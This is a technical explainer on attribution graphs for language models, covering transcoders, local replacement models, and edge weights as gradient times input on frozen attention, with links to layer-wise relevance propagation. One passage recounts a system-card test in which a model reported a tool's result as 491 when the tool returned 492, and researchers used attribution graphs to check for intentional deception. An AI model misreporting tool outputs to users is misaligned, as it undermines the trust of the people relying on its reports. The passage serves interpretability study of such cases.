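# Linear attribution in attribution graphs: completeness, linearization and error

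## What an attribution graph is, and the older methods it resembles

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model reached one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, internal units that often match a concept a person can name, and the candidate outputs. Each edge has a number that measures how much one node contributes to another. The graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can understand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the present form of the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), applying them to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. The core logic came from earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues.

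The numbers on the edges come from a linear calculation, although a language model is not linear. Two older attribution methods, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, similarly apply linear calculations to nonlinear models, and both have well-known faults.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at that token's position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. The final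 vector is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers added, and the model converts it into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

The two main kinds of layer are multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process information within one position, and attention layers, which move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). An attention layer contains several heads, each with two parts. The query-key part compares positions and produces the attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much the head draws from each position. The output-value part determines what the head moves by applying a fixed linear map to the vectors at the source positions. The head then adds the weighted sum of the mapped vectors to the stream at the receiving position. If the pattern gives one earlier token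 a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, the head adds 0.9 times the first token's mapped vector plus 0.1 times the second's. With the pattern fixed, doubling a source vector doubles its contribution, but the pattern itself depends nonlinearly on the input.

An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units in the middle are the neurons. A common textbook choice for the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Before most layers, a smaller step called normalization divides the vector by a measure of its size. Normalization is also nonlinear, since doubling the vector doesn't change the result.

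### From neurons to features

Many neurons in a model respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor nodes for a graph of the model's computation. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network whose units, called features, are sparsely active, meaning that nearly all of them are zero on any given token. Many features match something a person can name, such as Texas or the start of an acronym.

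A transcoder is a network of this kind that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each feature has an encoder vector and at least one decoder vector. The match between the encoder vector and the residual stream determines the feature's pre-activation. The feature's activation equals its pre-activation if that exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. Each active feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the predicted MLP output. Training penalizes both prediction error and the amount of feature activity. A sparse autoencoder, a more common tool, instead reconstructs a set of activations from those same activations. Because a transcoder maps the MLP's input to its output, its features replace the MLP's nonlinearity, so no MLP nonlinearity remains between one feature's activation and the next feature's pre-activation.

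In a per-layer transcoder (PLT) each feature writes to one MLP output, at its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) a feature still reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is then a sum over features from every layer up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

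Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors from layer $\ell'$ to layer $\ell$. A PLT keeps only the term where the two layers are the same. When a concept persists through many layers, separate per-layer dictionaries may each have to relearn it, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The graph then contains a long chain of near-copies where a CLT could use a single node. CLTs take more compute to train. In a replication across several organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally beat PLTs even with equal parameter counts, though PLTs were not dramatically worse.

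Researchers now dispute whether features are needed at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits on the neurons directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for the puzzling neurons of InceptionV1, an early image model. Using neurons does not remove the problem of linear attribution, since Arora and colleagues also use gradients to score connections. Ameisen and colleagues had already allowed for neurons as nodes. Neurons do avoid reconstruction error, because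 they are the MLP's own units.

### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP layer and runs the attention layers as usual. Ameisen and colleagues first measured how often its most probable next token matched the original model's. They chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, to filter out trivial cases. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the top tokens matched on 50% of these prompts.

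That is too inaccurate a copy to explain a particular output, and small errors compound from layer to layer. Researchers therefore build a local replacement model for the prompt they want to study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalization denominators, the numbers by which it divides each vector. They put these into the replacement model as constants, a step known as freezing. At every layer and position, they also add a constant equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction.

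| | Original model | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | Neurons | Transcoder features | Transcoder features plus constant errors |
| Attention patterns | Vary with the input | Vary with the input | Constants from the original's run |
| Normalization denominators | Vary with the input | Vary with the input | Constants from the original's run |
| Valid for | Any prompt | Any prompt | One prompt |
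| Agreement with the original | – | Same top token on about half of the test prompts, at best, for the 18-layer model | Exact on that prompt |

The totals in the last column agree exactly because the error terms are defined to make them match, so the agreement would be exact even with a poor transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. They call the harder property mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the replacement model reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original, and they test for it by perturbing both models and comparing the responses.

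### One graph: Dallas, Texas, Austin

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on its prompt. It has four types of node:

- token embeddings, one for each token of the prompt;
- features, one node for each feature active at a given position;
- error nodes, one for each layer and position, which hold the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce;
- output nodes, for the logits of the most probable next tokens.

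Edges run from embeddings, features and error nodes to features and outputs. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the graph does not represent how the error arose. An edge's weight is the linear contribution of its source to the target's pre-activation or logit.

Lindsey and colleagues ran the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The resulting graph is easiest to read backward from the output node for "Austin". Some of the edges into that node come from features labeled "say Austin", which promote "Austin" as the next token. Following the edges back from these features leads to features for Texas, and then to the token "Dallas". The prompt never mentions Texas, so the graph supports the view that the model worked in two steps, first from the city to its state and then from the state to its capital. The graph also contains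 shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so the two steps are only part of how the model reached its answer.

"Dallas" appears several tokens before the end of the prompt, and only attention heads can carry information between positions. The edges include what the heads carried, but they don't show why the heads attended to "Dallas", because the attention patterns are treated as constants here. Kamath and colleagues devised one way to add this information. Another comes from the OpenMOSS research group, which replaces both attention layers and MLPs with sparse units. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, now displays a Dallas–Austin graph with these extra attention nodes.

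A raw graph is far too large to read this way. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Software prunes the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which still leaves hundreds of nodes. Researchers then use their judgment to group related features into supernodes by hand, so a single box marked "Texas" may stand for several features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this grouping by clustering and found that no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

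The graph also describes a single run. Lindsey and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" and contrast them with general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

### Who makes the graphs

In its first studies, Anthropic used the graphs to investigate ten behaviors of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including multi-step reasoning and planning. Participants in its fellowship program then released circuit-tracer, an open library that builds the graphs for small open models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, wrote its own library. The company Goodfire used CLTs to study how GPT-2 continues the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. By the time Lindsey and colleagues published their joint account, people had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

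The method has since spread beyond text. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for diffusion models, which generate images over many small steps, and finds that attribution shifts from the text side of the network to the image side as generation proceeds. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses circuit-tracer to study linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Other work improves the method. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for the slow work of labeling and grouping, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) tests a CLT that divides a budget of active features flexibly among layers.

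Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, contains the latest detailed use by a frontier laboratory. It describes a test in which a software tool returned the wrong answer to a math problem, 492 instead of 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers computed an attribution graph to investigate whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. In place of transcoders, the graph used weakly causal crosscoders, a related kind of sparse network whose features also read at one layer and write to that layer and later ones. The graph showed two competing routes to the output. One ran from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result, and a stronger one ran from an "ends in 91" feature that the model had computed while reading the question, before it called the tool. Anthropic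 took this as a more benign explanation than intentional deception, although it also found that deception-related features became active after the model had given the number. The benign explanation rests on the relative strength of the two routes, and Anthropic describes no intervention on them that would confirm it.

Later system cards rely on other tools. In April 2026, Anthropic's list of recurring methods for looking inside Claude Mythos Preview included gradients but not attribution graphs. In some cases, the researchers identified causally important features by computing "gradient attributions of model outputs to feature activations". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relied on natural language autoencoders, which turn an internal activation into a written description, to look inside the models.

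### The older methods and their two problems

Gradient times input scores each input $x_i$ of a network by multiplying its value by the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to it, which gives $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. The derivative is the local slope, the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in the input. If the function is linear with no constant term, such as $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, the scores are the terms of the sum, so they give each input's exact contribution to the output. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the scores are 6 and 2, which add up to the output of 8.

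Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backward through the network, one layer at a time. It divides each unit's score among the unit's inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the unit's activation. If a unit has a score of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. LRP is a family of such rules, some of which add a small number to the sum of the contributions before dividing by it, so that the shares do not become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input.

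Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to the quantity they explain. Papers on LRP call it conservation. Some methods compare the output with the output for a baseline input, such as a blank image, and their attributions should sum to the difference. Completeness is a weak condition, because a method that always assigned the entire output to the first input would satisfy it. Papers on attribution graphs also report a different quantity called a "completeness score", which measures how little of the nodes' input comes from error nodes.

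Gradient times input can fail this condition even on a single unit. Let the output be $y = \max(0,\, 2x - 3)$, with $x = 2$. The output is 1 and the slope is 2, so the score is $2 \times 2 = 4$, four times the output. The method gives no score to the constant −3, although it affects the output.

The other problem can arise even when the scores sum exactly to the output. Let $y = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. The output is 2, and the scores are 3 and −1, which sum to 2. Someone who reads the score of 3 as the effect of removing $x_1$ would expect the output to fall by 3, but it falls by only 2 because the ReLU stops it at zero. With the inputs swapped, so that $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 0 and both scores are 0 because the local slope is 0, even though raising $x_1$ to 5 would lift the output to 2.

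An edge weight in an attribution graph is also a value multiplied by a slope, but researchers compute it on the local replacement model instead of the original model. In the local replacement model, frozen constants and transcoder features replace most of the nonlinear steps, and Ameisen and colleagues argue that this makes attribution "a well-defined, principled operation". Their argument is sound for the local replacement model, but people who read the graphs want to understand the original model, where attention patterns shift when the input changes and the MLPs are still nonlinear. A plausible graph is not enough to show that the attributions hold there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that feature attribution and sparse autoencoders can both yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.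 The question is therefore whether the construction removes the two old problems or only moves them into the error nodes, the frozen quantities and the feature thresholds, and how well the edges predict the effects of interventions on the original model.

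## Edge weights as gradient times input on a frozen model

An edge weight is gradient times input, computed on a model whose attention patterns and normalization denominators are frozen. Researchers working on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) proposed the same freezing in 2022 to fix scores that did not add up to a transformer's output.

### The formula

Consider a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, both from per-layer transcoders. The source has activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, so it adds the vector $a_s d_s$ to the residual stream. The attention layers and residual connections between the two features carry some version of this vector to the target. The target's encoder vector $e_t$ then determines how much the arriving vector adds to the pre-activation, through a dot product (multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results). Ameisen and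 colleagues define the edge weight as the product of these parts:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, d_s^{\top} J \, e_t$$

The matrix $J$ is a Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every coordinate of one vector with respect to every coordinate of another. It describes how a small change to the residual stream at the source's layer and position would change the vector that the target reads. Ameisen and colleagues compute $J$ on the original model, but treat the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants. This is called a stop-gradient. The software uses these values as usual when it runs the model, but treats their derivatives as zero when it computes $J$.

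The product $d_s^{\top} J e_t$ is the virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$. The edge weight is therefore an activation times a virtual weight, just as a neuron in an ordinary neural network contributes its activation times the weight of the connection. Elhage and colleagues had used the term "virtual weights" for implicit connections between layers that may be far apart, which they computed by multiplying one layer's output weights by another's input weights.

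The other kinds of node fit the same formula, with different vectors at the two ends:

| Node | Vector it adds to the stream | Vector that reads the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | The embedding | None |
| Feature | Activation times decoder vector | Encoder vector |
| Error node | The transcoder's error | None |
| Output logit | None | The token's unembedding vector minus the average one |

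A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the final residual stream. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to test whether the Qwen-3 models choose words in advance, describes subtracting the average unembedding vector from the token's own. This removes contributions that raise every logit equally, which have no effect on the prediction because the model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

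A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder vector $d_s^{\ell}$ for each layer $\ell$ that it writes to. Its edge weight adds up the contributions from every layer between the source's own layer $\ell_s$ and the last one before the target's layer $\ell_t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J^{\ell} \, e_t$$

A single edge can therefore combine a push at one layer with an opposite push at another.

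### The Jacobian as a sum over paths

With the MLP outputs constant, a vector can travel from source to target in only two ways at each layer. It can stay in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged. Or it can pass through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's output-value matrix $M_h$ and by the attention weight $\alpha$ that the receiving position gives to the sending one. A path is one choice of step at each layer, and the Jacobian is the sum over all paths $p$ of the product of their steps:

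$$J = \sum_{p} \pi_1 \pi_2 \cdots \pi_n, \qquad \pi_i = I \ \text{ or } \ \alpha M_h$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the frozen normalization factors are additional constant multipliers. If the source and target are at the same position, one path runs through the residual stream alone and contributes $a_s$ times the dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors. If they are at different positions, every path includes at least one attention head.

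The number of paths grows very quickly with the number of layers they cross. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a gap of ten layers allows $13^{10}$ combinations of steps, or about 138 billion, even before counting the positions a path can visit. The software computes the sum over all paths by matrix multiplication, working backward from the target, without listing them.

### One edge, step by step

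Suppose a source feature has activation 3 and decoder vector $(2, 0)$, and a target feature at a later position has encoder vector $(0, 4)$. One attention head connects the two positions with an attention weight of 0.5, and its output-value matrix maps $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. Normalization multiplies the residual stream by 0.5 before the target reads it.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The source writes $3 \times (2, 0)$ | $(6, 0)$ |
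| The head's output-value matrix moves this to the second coordinate | $(0, 6)$ |
| The attention weight multiplies it by 0.5 | $(0, 3)$ |
| Normalization multiplies it by 0.5 | $(0, 1.5)$ |
| The target takes the dot product with $(0, 4)$ | $6$ |

The edge weight is 6. The virtual weight is 2, because each unit of the source's activation adds 2 to the target's pre-activation.

If a second head connects the same positions, with an attention weight of 0.25 and a matrix that turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, -1)$, its path contributes −3 by the same steps, and the edge weight falls from 6 to 3. The graph records only this total, so a weight near zero can mean either that two features are unrelated or that large contributions through different heads cancelled.

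In practice, the software does the calculation in the other direction. It starts with the encoder vector $(0, 4)$, multiplies it by the normalization factor to get $(0, 2)$, and passes it backward through the first head, which gives $(1, 0)$ at the source's position. The dot product of this vector with the source's decoder vector $(2, 0)$ is 2, and multiplying by the source's activation of 3 gives 6 again. The software can reuse $(1, 0)$ for every other source at that layer and position. For example, a second feature there with activation 2 and decoder vector $(1, 5)$ has an edge weight of $2 \times 1 = 2$, which the software can compute without another backward pass.

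One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the compute needed for a full graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits this compute by calculating incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features. Attribution then takes seconds on the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter model.

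### Why this is gradient times input

To match the edge weight to gradient times input, take the target's pre-activation $h_t$ as the output and the source's activation $a_s$ as the input. In the frozen model, $h_t$ changes by $w_{s \to t}$ for every unit of change in $a_s$, so the virtual weight is the derivative, and

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t} = a_s \, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s}$$

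Ameisen and colleagues give this derivative, with stop-gradients on the nonlinear parts, as an alternative definition of the virtual weight. In the one-head example, the derivative is 2 and the input is 3, so the score is 6. Because the frozen model is linear between the two features, the score also holds for large changes, and turning the source off lowers the target's pre-activation by exactly 6. In the original model, the attention weight might also change, so the result could be different.

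The stop-gradient on MLP outputs also separates direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose the same source also drives an intermediate feature whose activation is twice the source's, or 6, and which adds its own activation to the target. The target's pre-activation is then $6 + 6 = 12$. If the derivative could pass through the intermediate feature, the source would have a slope of 4 and a score of 12. The intermediate feature would still score 6, for a total of 18 instead of 12. With the stop-gradient, the source and the intermediate feature each have an edge of 6 to the target, and the indirect route appears in the graph as an edge from the source to the intermediate feature followed by one from there to the target.

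### Why gradient times input fails on an ordinary transformer

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) studied which parts of an input led a transformer to its output, such as the words that made a classifier label a film review as positive. This is an older question than the one attribution graphs address. They showed that gradient times input, a common way to answer it, generally gives scores that don't sum to the output on transformers. They traced the failure to the attention heads and LayerNorm, a common form of normalization.

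Their method was to treat gradient times input as a form of LRP. Let a component have inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, and let $R$ be the score, or relevance, that each one receives. By the chain rule of calculus, gradient times input passes relevance backward through the component like this:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j} \, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Each component can then be tested separately for conservation, which means that the relevance of its inputs adds up to the relevance of its outputs. If every component conserves relevance, the scores for the whole network add up to its output.

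Gradient times input fails for components whose output doesn't grow in proportion to their inputs. The sum of $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$ over all inputs is the rate at which $f$ grows when all the inputs grow in proportion. This sum equals the output exactly when raising every input by 1% raises the output by 1%, as in a linear function without a constant term.

Normalization is the extreme case, because scaling up its input doesn't change its output. Dividing the vector $x = (3, 4)$ by its length, 5, gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. The output to explain is the first coordinate, 0.6. Its derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $1/5 - 9/125 = 0.128$ and $-12/125 = -0.096$. Multiplying these by the inputs gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0. If we treat the length as a constant 5, the derivatives are 0.2 and 0, and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output.

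LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each one and divides by a measure of their spread, $\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For this operation Ali and colleagues proved that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_j R(y_j)$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about 0.001% of the relevance remains after the step. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse".

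Attention heads fail in a less drastic way. A head's output at position $j$ is a weighted sum $y_j = \sum_i x_i p_{ij}$, in which the attention weights $p_{ij}$ themselves depend on the inputs. Each weight comes from a matching score $q_{ij}$ between the vector at the sending position and the vector at the receiving one, called the query. Let $x'_j$ stand for the query vectors. Ali and colleagues proved that

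$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The extra term contains the covariance between the matching scores and the vectors, which measures how much the two vary together across positions. The covariance is rarely zero, because the scores are computed from the vectors. Ali and colleagues state the result for vectors and scores that average to zero under the attention weights. Their general formula replaces the doubled covariance with two terms that each equal the covariance, so the result holds without that assumption.

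An example with single numbers in place of vectors shows how large the error can be. Let two positions hold the values 1 and −1, let the query be 1.1, and let each matching score be the value times the query. The softmax function, which converts scores into weights that sum to 1, gives attention weights of about 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is about $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. Gradient times input gives the two values scores of about 1.1 and 0.1 and the query a score of about 0.4. These total about 1.6, twice the output. With the attention weights frozen, the scores are about 0.9, −0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.8. Freezing gives the −1 a negative score, equal to its term in the weighted sum. The ordinary gradient gives it a positive score because lowering that value further would reduce its attention weight enough to raise the output.

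### The repair: two rules and one line of code

Ali and colleagues replaced the faulty steps with two LRP rules. For an attention head, they treat the attention weights as the fixed weights of a linear layer and divide each output's relevance in proportion to what each position contributed:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i \, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} \, p_{i'j}} \, R(y_j)$$

For LayerNorm, they treat the division as multiplication by a constant. The remaining step, subtracting the mean, is linear, and relevance passes through it by the same proportional rule. The constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the shares, so it cancels. In the example with $(3, 4)$, all of the 0.6 goes to the first coordinate, whatever the length.

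Nobody has to program these rules separately. In a linear layer with weights $w_{ij}$, the derivative of $y_j$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_{ij}$, and the general formula for gradient times input becomes

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i \, w_{ij}}{y_j} \, R(y_j)$$

When the attention weights and normalization denominators are held constant, attention and normalization are both linear, so ordinary gradient times input gives the same scores as the basic LRP rule. Ali and colleagues therefore recommend calling `detach()`, PyTorch's stop-gradient function, on those two quantities and then running gradient times input as usual. This is also faster because there are fewer derivatives to compute. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, an explanation took 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified method.

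The software for attribution graphs makes the same calls. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes detaching the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the feature activations before running the backward pass. An edge weight is therefore also an LRP score, equal to the share of relevance that reaches the source when LRP starts with the target's pre-activation as the relevance and passes it backward through the frozen layers.

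### What the repair achieved

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on two trained transformers, one that classified SST-2 reviews and one that classified MNIST handwritten digits, with each image divided into patches. For each example, they compared the model's output score with the sum of the attributions. With both rules, the sums followed the outputs closely. The researchers explained the small deviations by the constant terms in the linear layers, which receive no score. With plain gradient times input, the sums were far from the outputs, and on MNIST the two were almost anticorrelated, so a higher output tended to come with a lower sum.

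They then tested whether the scores identified the inputs that mattered. In one test, they replaced every word in a text with an "unknown" marker, restored the real words from most to least relevant, and recorded the probability of the correct class at each step. A larger area under the resulting curve means the ranking put the important inputs first. They ran similar tests on graph-structured data, including molecules.

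| Dataset | Random order | Gradient times input | Attention frozen | Normalization frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Semaine (emotion in dialogue) | 0.432 | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.324 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

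Freezing both quantities gave the best result on all nine datasets in the study, including the four not listed. Most of the gain came from freezing normalization, as the size of the collapse would suggest. Freezing attention alone made little difference on most datasets and was slightly harmful on IMDB. A second test removed the least relevant inputs first and measured how far the output moved. Freezing both was again best on every dataset, and on SST-2 it reduced the error from 2.10 to 1.56.

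These tests ran on the real classifiers, whose attention patterns and normalization could change as words were added or removed. They are good evidence that frozen scores rank inputs better than unfrozen scores do, but weaker evidence about the sizes of the scores, because a ranking can be right even if a score of 6 corresponds to a change of 2. Readers of attribution graphs usually care about both the ranking and the sizes. The models were also much smaller than current language models, and they classified their inputs instead of generating text.

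Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. However, common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" were among those that pushed the prediction most strongly toward "positive", while "chan" was among those that pushed it most strongly toward "negative".

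### The same idea in circuit research

Elhage and colleagues, in a separate line of work, had the idea of freezing attention a few months earlier, in December 2021. They proposed a thought experiment that runs a model twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. In the attention-only models they studied, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. They wanted to study what information heads move separately from which positions heads attend to, and their argument did not involve conservation. They left normalization out of their analysis because they considered it a variable scaling.

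Their models had no MLP layers, and the method could not handle an MLP's nonlinearity. Two groups solved this with transcoders. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) derived the edge between two features at the same position as the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. They extended this to attention heads by holding the attention patterns fixed. They treated normalization as multiplication by a constant, which they estimated by comparing the vector's length before and after the step. They note in a footnote that this procedure computes the "input-times-gradient" attribution from the explainability literature. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a similar graph for GPT-2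 Small, using sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs and transcoders for the MLPs. They defined a node's attribution as its activation times a gradient, and explained the attention scores in a separate step.

Ameisen and colleagues cite both papers as the closest to their own, and list cross-layer features, error nodes and a more global pruning method among the differences. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) had also already published the connection to LRP. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, they used the rules of Ali and colleagues to explain why a model judges two sentences similar, and noted that the rules match the way Elhage and colleagues make transformers linear.

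The formula is now standard. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) uses it in an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take images as well as text. In *DifFRACT*, the diffusion model's attention layers process text and image positions together, so the frozen Jacobian also produces edges between text and image features in both directions.

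### Where attribution graphs differ from LRP

Ali and colleagues froze attention and normalization but not the MLPs, so their gradients use the local slope of the MLP's nonlinear function. A ReLU still conserves relevance under this method, because an active ReLU passes its input on unchanged. Many transformers use a smoother function called GELU, which breaks conservation. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84 but has a slope of 1.08, so gradient times input assigns a score that is too large. Vasileiou and Eberle correct this by assigning relevance in proportion to the activation.

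Graphs that use neurons as nodes need a similar correction. *ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically groups and describes the nodes of a graph, uses the neuron-based tracing method of Arora and colleagues. It treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, the ratio of the function's output to its input on the prompt. For GELU at an input of 1, this constant would be 0.84. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations together. If the activations are 2 and 3, their product is 6, and gradient times input would score each at 6. Halving the gradient reduces each score to 3, so the scores sum to the product.

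Transcoders avoid the MLP's nonlinear function altogether. An edge into a feature ends at the feature's pre-activation, before its threshold applies, and edges out of the feature start from its activation. Besides helping with conservation, this makes it possible to describe how two features are connected in general. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that a gradient through a real MLP can't do this because it changes with every input, whereas the dot product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector is the same on every prompt. They took dot products between one feature's encoder vector and all the token embeddings, and found that the feature responded most to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". They concluded that it detects Eastern European (mainly Polish) surnames, without looking at any text on which it was active.

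Edges that pass through attention lack this stability. In the worked example, the virtual weight of 2 includes an attention weight of 0.5. If the head's attention weight were 0.1 on another prompt, the virtual weight would be 0.4, even though neither feature had changed.

Ali and colleagues pass relevance all the way back to the input and report one score per word or image patch, whereas an attribution graph stops at every feature along the way. Researchers can therefore use it to explain why an internal feature was active, as well as why the model produced an output. Ge and colleagues did this for a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active on text inside square brackets. On a sequence with one pair of brackets inside another, they found that an opening-bracket feature promoted it, mostly through a single attention head, while a closing-bracket feature suppressed it through the same head. At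 a token inside the outer pair but after the inner pair had closed, the opening-bracket feature's contribution was 314% of the target feature's activation, and negative contributions offset the excess.

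## What the edges add up to

A contribution can be 314% of a total only if some of the other contributions are negative. In an attribution graph, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, and the paths through the whole graph add up to the output logit. Both sums are exact in the local replacement model if they include its constant terms.

### The sum at one feature

Because the frozen layers between sources and target are linear, the vector that a target feature reads is a sum with one term for each source, plus any constants. The dot product with the target's encoder vector turns each term into an edge weight:

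$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} + b_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the target's pre-activation, $s$ runs over embeddings, error nodes and active features at earlier layers, and $b_t$ collects the constant terms, or biases. Ameisen and colleagues give the same result without $b_t$. Their printed formula sums the virtual weights $w_{s \to t}$, but they describe it as the sum of the incoming edges, and only the edge weights give the right total.

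### From single edges to whole paths

An active feature passes its pre-activation on unchanged, so $a_s = h_s$. Each feature's activation is then itself a sum of edges, and we can substitute that sum into every edge that leaves the feature:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_r A_{r \to s} + b_s\Big)\, w_{s \to t}$$

Each substitution moves to an earlier layer, so the process must end. It ends at the embeddings, error nodes and biases, which have no incoming edges. For an output $y$, the result is

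$$y = \sum_{\text{embeddings}} P_r + \sum_{\text{errors}} P_r + \sum_{\text{biases}} P_b$$

where $P_r$ adds up all the paths from source $r$ to the output. A path through features $s_1, \dots, s_n$ contributes its first edge weight times the virtual weights along the rest of the route:

$$A_{r \to s_1}\, w_{s_1 \to s_2} \cdots w_{s_n \to y}$$

A bias contributes in the same way, except that its value replaces the first edge weight. The output node takes the dot product of the residual stream with the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector, so $y$ is strictly the token's logit minus the average logit.

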